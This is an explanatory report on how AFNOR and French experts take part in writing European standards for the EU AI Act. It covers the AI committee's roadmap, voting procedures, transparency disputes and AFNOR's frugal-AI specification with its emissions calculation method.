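# AFNOR and French participation in writing standards for the EU AI Act

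## What AFNOR is and how it came to lead France's AI standards work

The Association française de normalisation (AFNOR) is France's national standards body and represents the country in European and international standardization. A standard is a reference document, agreed by consensus among interested parties, that sets out rules, characteristics or good practice for a product, service, method or organisation. French experts help write standards for cement, drinking water and trains, and have also worked on standards for artificial intelligence since at least 2019.

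AI standards matter more than most because of the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation. The Act places its heaviest product requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, but states those requirements in general terms. European committees write the technical detail, and French companies, laboratories and ministries take part through AFNOR.

### An association with a public mission and a business

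AFNOR dates from 1926. The official business register, in INSEE's *Situation au répertoire Sirene* (2025), lists it as an association of recognised public utility, so it is neither a ministry nor an ordinary company. *Décret no 2009-697 du 16 juin 2009 relatif à la normalisation* (2009), published in the Journal officiel de la République française, sets out its present role. The decree defines standardization as an activity of general interest and has AFNOR steer it and hold the French seat in the European and international standards bodies. The state supervises AFNOR through the interministerial delegate for standards, who acts as government commissioner and has eight working days to oppose a board decision that breaks the law, conflicts with national standards policy or endangers the public mission.

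The decree also requires AFNOR to keep separate accounts for its general-interest work, because the rest of the group operates commercially. The AFNOR Group dates from 2004, when AFNOR merged with the French quality assurance association, according to Translucide's *AFNOR* (2024). A public subsidy covers part of its activities. The group has about 1,200 staff worldwide and 1,500 members, according to *IA* (Fauroux, 2025), a set of AFNOR slides. In Motherbase's *Providing trust since 1926*, the group describes standardization as general-interest work, and certification, publishing and training as competitive activities. For AI, AFNOR promotes both kinds of work in the same brochure, which invites companies to join its standards committees and offers them AI courses for quality managers, buyers and makers of medical devices.

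AFNOR urges French companies to take AI standards seriously, and it also earns money when they buy the standards, train in applying them and pay for certification. Its *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* acknowledges that the economic model rests partly on the sale of standards, and calls a change in that model inevitable in the coming years.

AFNOR belongs to four larger organisations. ISO and IEC, both in Geneva, write international standards. IEC handles electrical and electronic technology, and ISO handles nearly everything else. CEN and CENELEC split the European work in much the same way. AFNOR joined IEC and CENELEC only in January 2014, when it merged with the French electrotechnical union. ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI called SC 42, and CEN and CENELEC set up theirs, JTC 21, in June 2021. AFNOR runs the French mirror committee, which follows the work of both,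 agrees France's comments and votes, and appoints its experts. In many industries AFNOR delegates such work to a specialised bureau, but under the 2009 decree it keeps the subjects that many sectors share, and AI is clearly one of them.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal effect

Standards are voluntary in France unless ministers make them compulsory by order. The AI Act instead relies on a softer mechanism, which the European Commission explains in its FAQ.

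The process begins with a standardisation request, the Commission's formal order to CEN and CENELEC for standards that support a law. JTC 21 then drafts the standards. Commission officials attend the meetings and can flag problems early, but do not write the standards. Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission compares its content with the Act and, if the two match, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume a product that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers, and the burden of proving otherwise is on them. A standard that can support an EU law in this way is called a harmonised standard.

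A company may still ignore the standard and demonstrate compliance by other means, but it then has to build the whole argument itself. Hub France IA's *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA*, a report by a French AI association on its joint project with AFNOR, says the standards become "de facto" the requirements of the regulation. That seems right about the commercial pressure on companies, but it overstates the standards' legal force.

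The Commission's 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC covers ten subjects:

1. risk management
2. governance and quality of datasets
3. record keeping, through automatic logs
4. transparency and information for users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management by the provider, including monitoring after sale
10. conformity assessment

*AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists the quality management standard, EN 18286, as published by July 2026, and the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, datasets and cybersecurity as still drafts. A published standard gives a company no presumption of conformity until the Commission has assessed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

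CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard in full instead of writing their own, and the Commission prefers this where the text fits the Act. France can therefore argue its case both in the European committees and in SC 42, since wording that its experts secure in SC 42 may later become part of a European standard.

### The committee, the mandate and the roadmap

French work on AI standards began before the AI Act existed. In slides from October 2019, Patrick Bezombes, a retired general officer who chaired AFNOR's AI committee, listed what the committee had done so far. French experts had sent SC 42 definitions of autonomy and automation and a concept of human oversight. They had also drafted a standard on how organisations should govern ethics, which they meant to propose internationally. Bezombes was already preparing a national strategy, "a work still in progress and never ending".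 The weak point was money for travel to international meetings, which was a constant struggle to find. Bezombes wrote that without StandICT, an EU programme that pays experts to take part, he "simply would not have done it".

The government became involved in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act. One of its "Grands Défis", a series of publicly funded programmes for breakthrough technology, aimed to secure and certify systems that use AI and make them reliable. The prime minister's investment office, the SGPI, led the programme. One part went to Confiance.ai, an industrial consortium that builds methods and tools. AFNOR received the standards part, with a mandate to create an "environnement normatif de confiance" (a trusted framework of standards) for certifying critical AI systems. The French AI news site ActuIA reported that the junior minister for digital affairs,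 Cédric O, gave self-driving cars, aeronautics and space as examples of critical uses. The state put €1.2 million into the standards work.

The mandate was to define a national strategy and rally industry and researchers behind it, increase French influence over the standards that mattered to France, and bring in smaller companies and laboratories. AFNOR began by consulting about 260 French organisations and experts in the summer of 2021. In December it partnered with France Digitale, an association of start-ups and investors. According to ActuIA, very few start-ups had sat on the standards committees at any level until then, although France had 502 AI start-ups that year.

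For France's presidency of the EU Council in the first half of 2022, AFNOR and its European partners chose three topics: AI, gender equality and the new European standardization strategy, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The European Standardization Community supports the French Presidency of the Council* (2022). On 10 March, AFNOR hosted a conference on European AI leadership with Confiance.ai and BDVA, a European data and AI association. The speakers agreed that small firms needed to join standards work early, according to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC participated to an International Conference on Shaping European AI* (2022).

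AFNOR's roadmap followed, and the best date for it is April 2022. ActuIA's *AFNOR* page, a dated list of its articles, shows the news of the roadmap on 25 April 2022, and InCyber's *Trustworthy AI from certification to standardization*, which draws on interviews with AFNOR staff later that year, also gives April. Hub France IA puts the roadmap in March 2021, which cannot be right because AFNOR had no mandate until May 2021 and built the roadmap on the consultation that followed that summer. Hub France IA may have mistyped the year, if a first version circulated in March 2022.

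The roadmap has six axes. The right-hand column below sets them against the Commission's request, which came a year later.

| Axis | What AFNOR planned | Nearest subjects in the 2023 request |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trust | Definitions, technical requirements, metrics and controls for security, safety, explainability, robustness, transparency and fairness | Transparency, robustness, cybersecurity |
| 2. Governance and management | Standards on how an organisation manages AI, starting from its risks | Risk management, quality management |
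| 3. Oversight and reporting | Ways for a person to take back control at critical moments; reports and audits after incidents | Human oversight, monitoring after sale |
| 4. Certification bodies | Standards on the skills, methods and tools these bodies need | Conformity assessment |
| 5. Digital tools | Standards for simulation, synthetic data and digital twins | None directly |
| 6. Access to standards | Simpler access and use, with a consultation platform | None |

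The axes fit the request well, though AFNOR could read the Commission's 2021 proposal while it was writing. Three subjects of the request (datasets, record keeping and accuracy) have no axis of their own. The request does not list simulation, which has its own axis and is a natural concern for a country that builds aircraft and cars.

In 2022, under the second axis, AFNOR looked to two international projects, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems and ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management. ActuIA reported that they could become harmonised European standards. The European Commission later judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system in the Act, and asked for a new standard, now EN 18286. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 early was useful preparation for French companies, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

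By the autumn of 2022, the roadmap had produced two French proposals at European level: a unified approach to the characteristics of trustworthy AI and a catalogue of AI risks. Caroline de Condé, who headed the project at AFNOR, told InCyber about both.

### What small firms said, and what standards cost them

The platform that AFNOR had promised under the sixth axis began in October 2022 as a sixteen-month project with Hub France IA, supported by France Digitale. It was meant to explain standards to French AI companies, find out what they needed and recruit some of them to help draft standards.

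Two introductory sessions in June and July 2022 drew 73 and 39 people. A launch meeting and eight workshops on risk, ethics, innovation, law and the environmental impact of AI followed between October 2022 and April 2023. Participants met on Zoom and wrote on shared boards, anonymously if they wished. Total attendance at the nine later sessions was 251, counting people once for each session they attended. The average was 28 people per session, and the workshop on risk in banking had ten.

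From these discussions Hub France IA rated the "maturity" of two groups as high, medium or low.

| Issue | Users of AI systems | Providers of AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training and responsibility | Low | Medium |
| Bias | Low | High |
| Regulation and data governance | Medium | Medium |
| Explainability and transparency | Medium | No rating |
| Environmental impact | No rating | Low |

The users knew nothing about standards. Hub France IA found this natural, since users are at the end of the chain and do not design systems. That seems too relaxed, because a hospital or bank that buys a high-risk AI system has good reason to ask which standards the supplier followed, and it cannot ask if it has never heard of them.

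Providers expected to need standards to be sure of complying with the Act, but they objected to the price of the documents and the cost of implementing them, which they thought small firms could hardly afford. They also had difficulty finding and reading the relevant standards. Maya Noël, who ran France Digitale, had warned in December 2021 against underestimating the burden on the smallest players.

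The workshop results are very weak evidence about French industry as a whole. The participants came through Hub France IA's own mailings and earlier talks, so they already had some interest in the subject. Companies that had never thought about standards were probably less prepared than the ratings suggest. All the workshops also took place before the European Parliament adopted its position on the Act in June 2023, so the fears about cost were forecasts, made when nobody could know the final obligations or read the standards. The complaint about price still deserves some credit, because AFNOR co-organised the workshops and published the complaint even though it sells standards.

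The response so far has mostly made it cheaper to help write a standard. Under the 2009 decree, firms with fewer than 250 staff pay nothing towards drafting costs unless a larger group owns more than a quarter of them. Consumer associations, representative trade unions and public research bodies are also exempt. Anyone can read a draft French standard for free and comment on it during the public enquiry, which lasts at least fifteen days. AFNOR also offers newcomers a free introductory course, and companies can claim the research tax credit for their spending on standards work. AFNOR says in an undated brochure that small and medium-sized firms make up 24% of its participants. France Digitale reports in *Our work on standardisation* that it now has a permanent seat on the AI committee, which gives start-ups that can't spare staff some representation there.

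A ten-person company can sit on the committee for free but has to pay for the finished standard. Standards that ministers have made compulsory have been free to consult since 2009, and a decree of November 2021 added the right to download and print them, as EUROGIP's *Decree aims to improve the efficiency of the French standardisation system* (2021) explains. But harmonised standards under the AI Act are voluntary, so this rule does not apply to them.

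### The strategy for 2025–2030

The steering committee of the French standards system, which sits at AFNOR, has since written a national strategy for all sectors. It was public by February 2026, according to EUROGIP's *The French standardization strategy for 2025-2030 is now available!* (2026). Its few paragraphs on AI commit France to participating actively in SC 42 and JTC 21, bringing European ethical principles into international standards, and leading the work on adding sustainability objectives to those standards. The stated aim is for AI standards to include suitable requirements on transparency, risk management and fundamental rights, which would make compliance easier and French products more competitive.

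These aims would be hard to fail, because the AI passage contains no budget, number of experts, deadline or named standard that France wants to lead or change. The 2022 roadmap was more specific on almost every point. The firmest promises that affect AI apply to standards work in general. AFNOR wants writing a standard to take no more than twelve months by 2030, and it wants to replace the many experts who are close to retirement. On price, it mentions simpler and fairer access for small firms and preparing for a new economic model, but does not say who would pay if sales of standards fell.

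The strategy's most concrete AI project is in its chapter on safety at work. From 2027 the EU's new Machinery Regulation will require an independent body to certify machine safety systems that rely on machine learning. The strategy found no harmonised standard for judging how well such a system performs when nobody can explain its decisions. France is considering a project to write those standards and set up a French certification body for machines.

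## How a French position gets into a European AI standard

A French company can't join JTC 21 directly, because the committee draws its experts from the national standards bodies. To change a European AI standard, the company joins AFNOR's AI committee and persuades the other members. France then has to persuade the other countries, first in a working group and later in two votes, the Enquiry and the Formal Vote. Since October 2025, CEN and CENELEC have allowed some AI standards to skip the Formal Vote, so French comments have to arrive earlier.

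### Joining the French committee

Members of AFNOR's committee can follow JTC 21's drafts and meetings, which are closed to the public. CEN-CENELEC refers applicants to their national standards body and deals directly only with European organisations and international ones that want a formal liaison.

Larger firms pay AFNOR a fee to take part, but small firms take part for free. In an undated brochure, AFNOR says the fee covers guidance through French and international procedures. Staff time may well cost a company more than the fee. AFNOR estimates that an average standard takes one person one day a month for 18 months. The main AI standards have taken much longer than 18 months, and experts who also attend the European meetings will probably spend more time each month.

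The committee's rulebook, *Règles pour la normalisation française* (2017), has sections on the categories of interest that members represent and on how France appoints people to European and international groups. Members can file a complaint, and can appeal if they're not satisfied with the answer.

### Agreeing one French position

The 2009 decree gives formal authority over French positions to the steering committee of the French standards system, which must take account of as many interested parties as possible. The AI committee works out the comments on each draft.

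A single company has the most options at this stage. It can suggest a new standard, write the first version of a French comment or argue for voting against a draft. Its position can also be dropped without anyone outside France hearing of it. For example, a start-up might want a light robustness test for small systems, while a large manufacturer wants a strict one. If they can't agree, France will probably send a vague compromise or no comment.

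Poorly prepared comments are another weakness. In September 2025 the JTC 21 secretariat, run by the Danish standards body, asked national bodies to submit high-quality comments that reflected a national consensus. It also asked them to support newly appointed experts, because many newcomers had never drafted a standard. Both requests appear in its slides for government delegates, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025). The secretariat also advised public authorities to sit on the national committees so that they would learn early what was coming.

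### Arguing the point in a working group

JTC 21 has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, and five working groups. WG 1 advises on strategy, WG 2 handles operational matters such as risk and quality management, WG 3 covers engineering, WG 4 covers foundational and societal questions, and WG 5 covers cybersecurity.

Experts in these groups can still rewrite a clause, add a test or remove a requirement. The people who draft the text matter most. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024) lists the talents the committee needed, with one exclamation mark after people who can write and two after people who can build consensus. The committee wanted both kinds as project editors.

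The time for comments can be short. National experts received a working draft of the AI trustworthiness framework on 12 November 2024 and had until 10 December to respond, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024). In those four weeks, a French company had to read the draft, write its comments and persuade the rest of the committee.

A position also has to satisfy the European Commission. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and the Commission later decides whether to cite the standard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. French experts could therefore persuade the working group to accept a clause and still lose it when the Commission compared it with the AI Act.

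In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish the six drafts that were furthest behind. The working groups then receive each text "for information and final comments". An expert newly appointed by AFNOR therefore has less chance to shape those six drafts than one who joined in 2023.

### Voting at Enquiry and after it

At the Enquiry stage, a draft goes to all the national bodies for comments and a vote. AFNOR opens it to the French public, and the AI committee then agrees on France's response. This is the first chance for a company outside the committee to see the text and object.

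Under the normal procedure, the European committee works through the comments, revises the draft and sends it to the Formal Vote. A national body whose comments are all rejected at Enquiry can still vote against the final text, but by then it is too late to negotiate the substance. CEN has 34 national members, so France needs allies at both votes.

The October 2025 decision can limit the effect of a French comment. If the Enquiry result is positive, CEN and CENELEC can publish the standard without a Formal Vote. They will then deal with the comments in the next version, which JTC 21 is to start preparing immediately after publication, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. When a standard skips the Formal Vote, a French "yes, with comments" has the same effect on the first edition as a plain "yes". To change that edition,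 France and enough other countries have to vote against it.

The French government can still object to a standard after the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. Any member state or the European Parliament can object that the standard does not fully meet the legal requirements, and the Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. An objection can remove a standard's legal effect but can't add French wording to it.

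### French people in European posts

Patrick Bezombes has held the most senior French post in JTC 21. In slides introducing himself as chair of the French committee, Bezombes (2019) says that he wrote the French military doctrine on the use of AI before becoming a consultant to the French administration. By 25 May 2023 he was vice-chair of JTC 21, according to the programme of a conference held by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (*Agenda & presentation slides*, 2023). In February 2024 he was still vice-chair and also led WG 1 as its convenor.

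Bezombes is also convenor for TR 18347, a technical report on how the AI Act standards fit together. It will help companies navigate the standards, but StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes it as purely informative, with no requirements or guidance and no presumption of conformity. WG 1 also deals with strategy and coordination. Posts like these bring early information, contacts and some say over the agenda, but not the power to write obligations that companies must meet.

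Other French experts work more directly on the requirements. Lauriane Aufrant, a language-processing scientist at the public research institute Inria, contributes to two European standards on computer vision, EN 18281 and EN 18288, and to an international one on measuring the accuracy of language systems, ISO/IEC 23282. StandICT.eu's *Lauriane Aufrant* lists her as a convenor. The language standard illustrates the double route through SC 42 and JTC 21, because the two committees planned to develop it in parallel. Ilyes Azouani, who directs an AI testing laboratory at the French firm CLR Labs, revises comments on the robustness part of the trustworthiness framework, according to StandICT.eu's *Ilyes AZOUANI*. The wording of a standard often depends on how the editors answer each comment.

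Enrico Panai, another expert based in France, received StandICT.eu funding for work on the skills that AI ethicists need. Hub France IA had already recommended defining these skills after its workshops with AFNOR, and a European standard on them, EN 18274, came out in 2026. But they are not among the ten subjects on which the Commission asked for standards, so EN 18274 has little bearing on compliance with the Act.

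### What became of two French proposals

In 2022, AFNOR made two European proposals, one for a unified approach to trustworthy AI and one for a catalogue of AI risks. Hub France IA's report on its joint project with AFNOR later described France as leading work on both subjects and influencing the standards. AFNOR had an interest in that description, so the claim is worth checking against what happened to the two proposals.

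Judging by the titles, the first proposal probably became prEN 18229, the AI trustworthiness framework. In 2023 the Portail Qualité in Luxembourg listed a European draft called "Artificial Intelligence trustworthiness characterisation", a title very close to the French proposal's. By 2024 it listed the draft as "trustworthiness framework". The German standards body DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 9 April 2024 as the start of the project and places it in WG 4.

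The working draft that went to national experts in November 2024 was a single document that set general requirements and referred to other standards for the detail. JTC 21 then divided it. One Portail Qualité data sheet shows two parts, the first on logging, transparency and human oversight, and the second on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, logging, transparency and human oversight each had its own part, and robustness had become part 5. DIN issued the draft of part 1, on logging, that month, 27 months after the project began and nearly four years after AFNOR announced the French idea.

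If the inference is right, France succeeded in getting its subject onto the European work programme. Its influence on the text is much harder to establish. The original idea was a unified approach, but the current parts follow the subjects of the Commission's request almost one by one. Part 1 keeps some of the earlier ambition, since according to DIN's summary it will still provide common terminology and a method for adapting the requirements to different sectors. Nobody outside the process can check which clauses came from France, because CEN and CENELEC do not allow working documents to be shared beyond the bodies that cooperate in their work.

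The risk catalogue has been less successful. In February 2024 JTC 21 listed it with the risk management standard among the texts that would support the AI Act in 2026. The Luxembourg data sheets list it as a separate technical report, a checklist for AI risk management, and in July 2026 it was still a draft without a number. The checklist is useful, but companies are free to ignore it, and a technical report gives no presumption of conformity. Some of the French material may have moved into prEN 18228, the risk management standard, where it would carry more weight.

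### Deadlines that kept moving

| Date of the forecast | Who set or gave it | When the standards were due |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | European Commission, first request | April 2025 |
| February 2024 | JTC 21 | 2026, for trustworthiness, risk management and data |
| Second quarter of 2025 | European Commission, new request | August 2026 |
| September 2025 | JTC 21 secretariat | First standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026 |
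| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

More than a year before the first deadline, JTC 21 was already planning to miss it. In its 2024 slides, JTC 21 asked how to write solid standards in two years instead of the usual three to five, and suggested borrowing as much as possible from ISO, IEC and other organisations. The second deadline fell in the same month that the high-risk rules were due to apply, so companies would have had no time to prepare even if JTC 21 had met it.

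The secretariat blamed the delay on the technical difficulty of writing the first standards of their kind, the time needed for consensus and the number of inexperienced experts. These reasons are plausible, but the Commission's review suggests that problems with the drafts' basic structure and scope also contributed. The drafts still had these problems in early 2025, only weeks before the original deadline.

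The quality management standard, EN 18286, moved fastest. CEN and CENELEC announced its Enquiry in October 2025 and had published the standard by July 2026. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August that year. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The postponement gives JTC 21 time to finish the other standards, and French companies time to comment on those that have not yet been through Enquiry.

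France's official position is that standards take too long. In the national strategy, AFNOR and its partners point to "Draft Zero", an American pilot project to produce AI testing standards faster, and to private consortia with looser rules. The French authorities have also asked the Commission to cite finished standards more quickly, and intend to repeat the request when the EU revises its standardization regulation.

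AFNOR's most concrete proposal is for "normes éclair" (flash standards), which a committee would write in six months. AFNOR made the proposal with the French railway standards bureau, the government supported it, and the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed to a trial. The trial, which is not specific to AI, could produce its first lessons from 2026. *European Agile Specification*, an article by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, describes a similar plan by CEN and CENELEC for a quick document that might even give a presumption of conformity.

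Six months looks far too short for a standard like prEN 18229, where the experts disagreed about what to include. It might be enough for a narrow test method that most laboratories already agree on. The French strategy also requires faster work to remain inclusive and follow the World Trade Organization's principles for standards. The October 2025 shortcut only partly meets that condition, because it keeps the public Enquiry but allows CEN and CENELEC to publish before anyone has dealt with the comments.

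### Who takes part, and who can find out

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated the AI standards work. It argued that because harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice has held, the Commission must make sure people can see who writes them. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, have consultants name their clients, and make the minutes and working documents public. The Ombudsman sent the Commission detailed questions in September 2025.

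In its reply, the European Commission accepts that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has cited it. It argues that before then a draft has no legal effect, the public has no overriding interest in seeing it, and disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejects extending the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standards-writing, saying they would exclude the companies that build AI systems and know most about them.

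The second argument is stronger than the first. A standards committee without AI developers would write poor standards, but a company can disclose its interest and still take part. The argument about legal effect is correct, but it means the public gains full access only after the important choices have been made.

The Commission answers the charge of industry dominance by citing a JTC 21 survey, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The survey does not settle the matter, because some "independents" may be consultants with industry clients, and the complainants wanted to know whether they were. A count of experts also does not show who has time to attend every meeting and write the drafts. The critics lack data too, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body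 appointed each expert. AFNOR knows whom it has appointed, so information about the French experts should be among the easiest to publish, if they agreed.

Small firms and trade unions do hold some positions in the standards work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms at European level, leads WG 2, where experts write the risk and quality management standards. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness, which it proposed with Small Business Standards and which started in January 2023. CEN and CENELEC cite that group's newsletter, which has about 500 subscribers, as evidence of an unusual effort to inform the public. Thomas Barreau of France Digitale sits on a JTC 21 group that represents start-ups and small firms, according to France Digitale's *All year round*.

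The choice of experts matters more because the law gives them little guidance on fundamental rights. Before the AI Act was final, Ho-Dac, a law professor at Artois University, pointed out in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the proposed Act and the draft standardisation request both linked standards to those rights without explaining how the two should relate. JTC 21 has since begun a technical report on assessing AI's impact on fundamental rights, but it will be informative only.

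The Commission and CEN-CENELEC answer the charge of secrecy partly by pointing to the Enquiry, where anyone can read a draft and comment. That answer was fairly good when a revised text and a second vote, the Formal Vote, normally followed. It is weaker for a standard that skips the Formal Vote, because a French union or start-up that first sees the draft at Enquiry has to wait for the second edition to find out whether its comment made any difference.

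## How to apply AFNOR's specification on frugal AI

In 2024 AFNOR published AFNOR Spec 2314, a guide to measuring and reducing the environmental impact of AI. As a national standards body, it could do this without waiting for other countries to agree. The environment ministry started the project through its innovation laboratory, Ecolab. Juliette Fropier of Ecolab led the work, which ran from January to June. More than a hundred people contributed, from companies such as Orange and Schneider Electric, start-ups, universities and public agencies. The postal group La Poste paid part of the cost.

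A Spec is quick to write because only its working group has to agree to it. The full text, AFNOR's *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*, warns that nobody may present it as a French standard or the equivalent of one. Companies don't have to follow it, and doing so gives them no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The working group hoped that later European and international standards would draw on it.

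### Why efficient AI may not be frugal

An efficient AI system reaches a fixed result with as few resources per use as possible. Frugality starts instead with a limit on total resources, and the organisation asks what result would be good enough within that limit. The answer may be a less accurate model, a slower one or no AI at all.

Under the Spec, an AI service is frugal if it meets three conditions:

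1. Someone has demonstrated that the service needs AI, rather than another solution that uses fewer resources to meet the same objective.
2. The producer, the provider and the client all follow good practices to reduce the environmental impact.
3. The uses and needs aim to stay within planetary boundaries, and someone has questioned them beforehand.

Planetary boundaries are scientific estimates of how far people can disturb nine global processes, such as the climate and the use of fresh water, before ecosystems risk tipping into an unknown state.

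The specification gives the most practical advice on the first condition. A project team should describe the need without naming a solution. If it asks for a certain accuracy or response time, it should explain why a less demanding target would not be enough. It should also describe how people would handle the system's errors, for example by checking results by hand, and then ask whether that could be the normal way of working. The working group knew of cases where conventional signal processing was faster and cheaper than AI.

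The third condition is much weaker. The working group accepts that an environmental assessment can only compare two systems, so a company can't show that a single service stays within a planetary boundary. The group also declined to judge how useful AI services are in fields such as health and security, so in practice each company judges its own need.

### Calculating a year's impact

The calculation starts with a functional unit, which is the amount of service that the assessment covers. For an AI system, the unit is one year of availability for a given number of requests. Use should be steady during that year, or grow at a known rate. The result takes this form:

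**ax + b + cy**

- *a* is the environmental cost of one request (an "inference", in technical terms)
- *x* is the number of requests in the year
- *b* is the cost of training the model, plus other fixed costs
- *c* is the cost of retraining the model once
- *y* is the number of retrainings in the year, which can be zero

In a hypothetical example, a company's AI system answers 10 million requests a year and emits 2 g of CO2e per request (carbon dioxide equivalent, which puts all greenhouse gases on one scale). Training the model emitted 10 tonnes, and the company retrains it four times a year, emitting 1 tonne each time. The second and third columns of figures each show a different change to this case.

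| | Original case | Half the emissions per request, twice the requests | Same model, half the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions per request (*a*) | 2 g | 1 g | 2 g |
| Requests (*x*) | 10 million | 20 million | 5 million |
| All requests (*ax*) | 20 t | 20 t | 10 t |
| Training (*b*) | 10 t | 10 t | 10 t |
| Retraining (*cy*) | 4 t | 4 t | 4 t |
| **Total** | **34 t** | **34 t** | **24 t** |

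In the second case, the engineers have halved the emissions per request, and the company could truthfully advertise that. But the faster or cheaper service has attracted twice as many requests, so the total is still 34 tonnes. This is a rebound effect, in which a gain in efficiency leads people to consume more. In the third case, the company has kept the same model but decided that half the requests did not need AI, so the total falls by 10 tonnes.

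The formula covers only the AI system. To assess the whole service, the company adds the web servers, the networks and users' devices. It counts the manufacture, transport, use and disposal of all this equipment. It also has to count every training run, including failed ones, and the work of collecting and preparing data.

Most of the equipment does other work too, so the company has to calculate its share:

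- **User devices:** the share is the time spent on the service, divided by the device's total hours of use. In AFNOR's example, a device that someone uses seven hours a day for five years has 12,775 hours. A person who spent 100 of those hours on an AI service would add just under 0.8% of the device's footprint.
- **Networks:** the share is the service's part of all the data that the network carries over its lifetime.
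- **Data centres:** the share of manufacturing depends on time, as with user devices. For electricity, the company takes what its programs use and multiplies it by a factor above one, to cover cooling and other support equipment.

If another company trained the model, the user counts part of the environmental impact of training, in proportion to its share of all the requests the model will ever answer. Only the supplier could reasonably estimate the total number of requests.

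Measurements are better than estimates. A company can use a power meter or software such as CodeCarbon, which tracks a program's energy use while it runs. EcoLogits estimates the impact of requests to a commercial language model, and Green Algorithms is an online form that gives an estimate before a project starts. If none of this is possible, the company can use the processor's rated power, but has to declare the uncertainty. For electricity, it should use the emissions of the grid where the computers are, so a contract for green electricity doesn't change the result.

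The highest-priority indicators are climate change, depletion of minerals and metals, primary energy and electricity. Water, acidification, fine particles and ionising radiation come next, followed by toxicity. The working group chose the top indicators because public data exist for them, so the ranking is a poor guide to how serious each impact is. A company could report every top-priority indicator for a data centre in a very dry region and still leave out water.

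The last step is to compare the service with a realistic scenario without AI. For a driver-assistance system, this means an average car of today, which probably has some driver assistance already. The company then lists the indirect effects it expects. Self-driving cars, for instance, might lead people to travel further because they can work or sleep on the way. For each effect, the company says what it will do to prevent or reduce it, not counting carbon offsets. It only needs to describe the effects in words, because they are very hard to quantify.

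### What the method gives for a real service

The Spec's annexes apply the method to Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, but Annex 3 contains only formulas. The impact of a request is the electricity it uses, multiplied by the impact of the local electricity mix and by the data-centre factor, plus a share of the impact of making, transporting and disposing of the processor. The formula for training has the same structure.

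The figures are in the paper whose formulas the working group adapted, *Estimating the Environmental Impact of Generative-AI Services Using an LCA-Based Methodology*. Berthelot, Jay and colleagues (2024) ran the model on hardware similar to the original and measured its electricity use with power meters. Repeating the whole training would have cost too much, so they measured some of the steps and scaled up the result. They found that one visit to the website, which produces four images, emits 7.84 g of CO2e. A year of the service emits 360 tonnes and depletes metals as much as making 5,659 smartphones. Requests caused most of the emissions, and users' own devices caused most of the metal depletion.

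Training version 1.5 of the model took about 33,900 kWh and one inference took 0.00138 kWh, so training used as much electricity as nearly 25 million inferences. A popular image generator can exceed that number of inferences in a year, but a company that trains a large model for a few thousand employees never will, so *b* matters much more than *a* for that company.

A 2025 follow-up, *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services*, put the year's emissions at 463 tonnes, for 75 million visits and 150 million images. That is more than a quarter above the earlier estimate, at least partly because it includes the training of earlier versions of the model. Two companies could follow the Spec in good faith and report totals that differ by as much, depending on how much of a model's earlier development they count.

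The follow-up also raises two problems for anyone who applies the Spec. First, most companies will use software meters, which gave a result about 25% away from that of an external power meter when the researchers scaled it up to a full training run. Second, under the Spec's rule for networks, a company that halves its data traffic also halves its share of the network's impact, although the network may use almost as much electricity as before. This is because a fixed network uses much the same electricity however much data it carries, until it needs more capacity. The researchers do, however, share the Spec's central worry that more efficient generative AI could well lead to more use of it.

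### Choosing among the 31 good practices

The Spec also contains 31 good practices, which came from 83 participants in 60 organisations (47 private, seven public and six academic). The participants collected practices from their own projects and added a few from the scientific literature. They then rated the practices they knew, with one vote each, as low, moderate or high in frugality gain and in effort. A round table of experts made the final selection.

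The participants rated examining frugality in every AI project highest for gain, followed by training staff and then considering alternatives to AI. The easiest practice was reusing already trained models and sharing new ones. It also ranked in the top ten for gain, so it's a sensible place to start. Setting criteria for when to retrain a model was the second easiest.

The practices reduce different variables in the formula. Compressing a model reduces *a*, reusing a trained one reduces *b*, and stricter criteria for retraining reduce *y*. Questioning the need for AI is the main way to reduce *x*, or to avoid the whole sum.

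The working group acknowledges that these scores are opinions. Nobody measured how much any practice saves, the participants may not represent other organisations, and the practices do not account for rebound effects. The last omission is a weakness in a guide to frugality, because a company could adopt a dozen of the efficiency practices and still end up in the second case in the table above. The group proposed to update the collection every year and to measure the gains with the Spec's indicators.

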